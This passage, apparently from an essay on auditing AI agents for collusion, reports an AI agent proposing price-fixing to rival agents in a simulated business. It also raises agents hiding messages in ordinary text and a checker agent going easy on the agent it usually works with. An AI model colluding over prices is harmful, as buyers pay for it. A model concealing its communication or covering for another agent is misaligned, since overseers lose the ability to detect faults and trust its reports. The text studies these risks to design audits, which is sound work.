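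Newer agents can propose prices to each other. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a February 2026 report by the company Andon Labs on a simulated vending business. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to rival agents and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked". This is closer to an ordinary cartel than to the Q-learning experiments, and it is easier to investigate because the proposal itself is evidence. Investigators would lose that advantage if agents learned to hide messages in ordinary text, a possibility other researchers are studying.

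Several findings about pricing agents probably apply to other AI systems. When agents respond to each other, the outcome depends on all their policies, so an agent that behaves well with one partner may not do so with another. Agents built on the same model may make similar choices without communicating. An agent's explanation of its own behaviour may leave out what matters. These are reasons to test agents in the combinations people will use.

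The measurements are harder to transfer to other kinds of agent. A regret audit needs a profit figure for every period, many similar periods, and a way to estimate what a different action would have earned. Pricing agents meet all these requirements, but an agent that negotiates one large contract or helps write a research paper does not. There may also be no equivalent of the one-shot equilibrium price to compare its behaviour with.

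Low regret may not be desirable outside pricing. Buyers benefit when each seller pursues its own profit and undercuts its rivals, so restraint between sellers is a warning sign. But agents that share a limited resource, such as computing time, should often show restraint, and an agent that takes as much as it can would have the lowest regret. *Colosseum* (2026) deals with auditing for collusion among agents that are supposed to cooperate, where an auditor has to distinguish unwanted cooperation from the kind people want.

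Suppose a company uses one agent to write software and another to check it. The company wants them to work together, but not to let faults through. It could plant known faults and count how many the checker reports, which gives a clear measure that doesn't require prices or profits. To find out whether the checker is more lenient towards the agent it normally works with, the company would have to plant faults in that agent's work as well as in work by human programmers.
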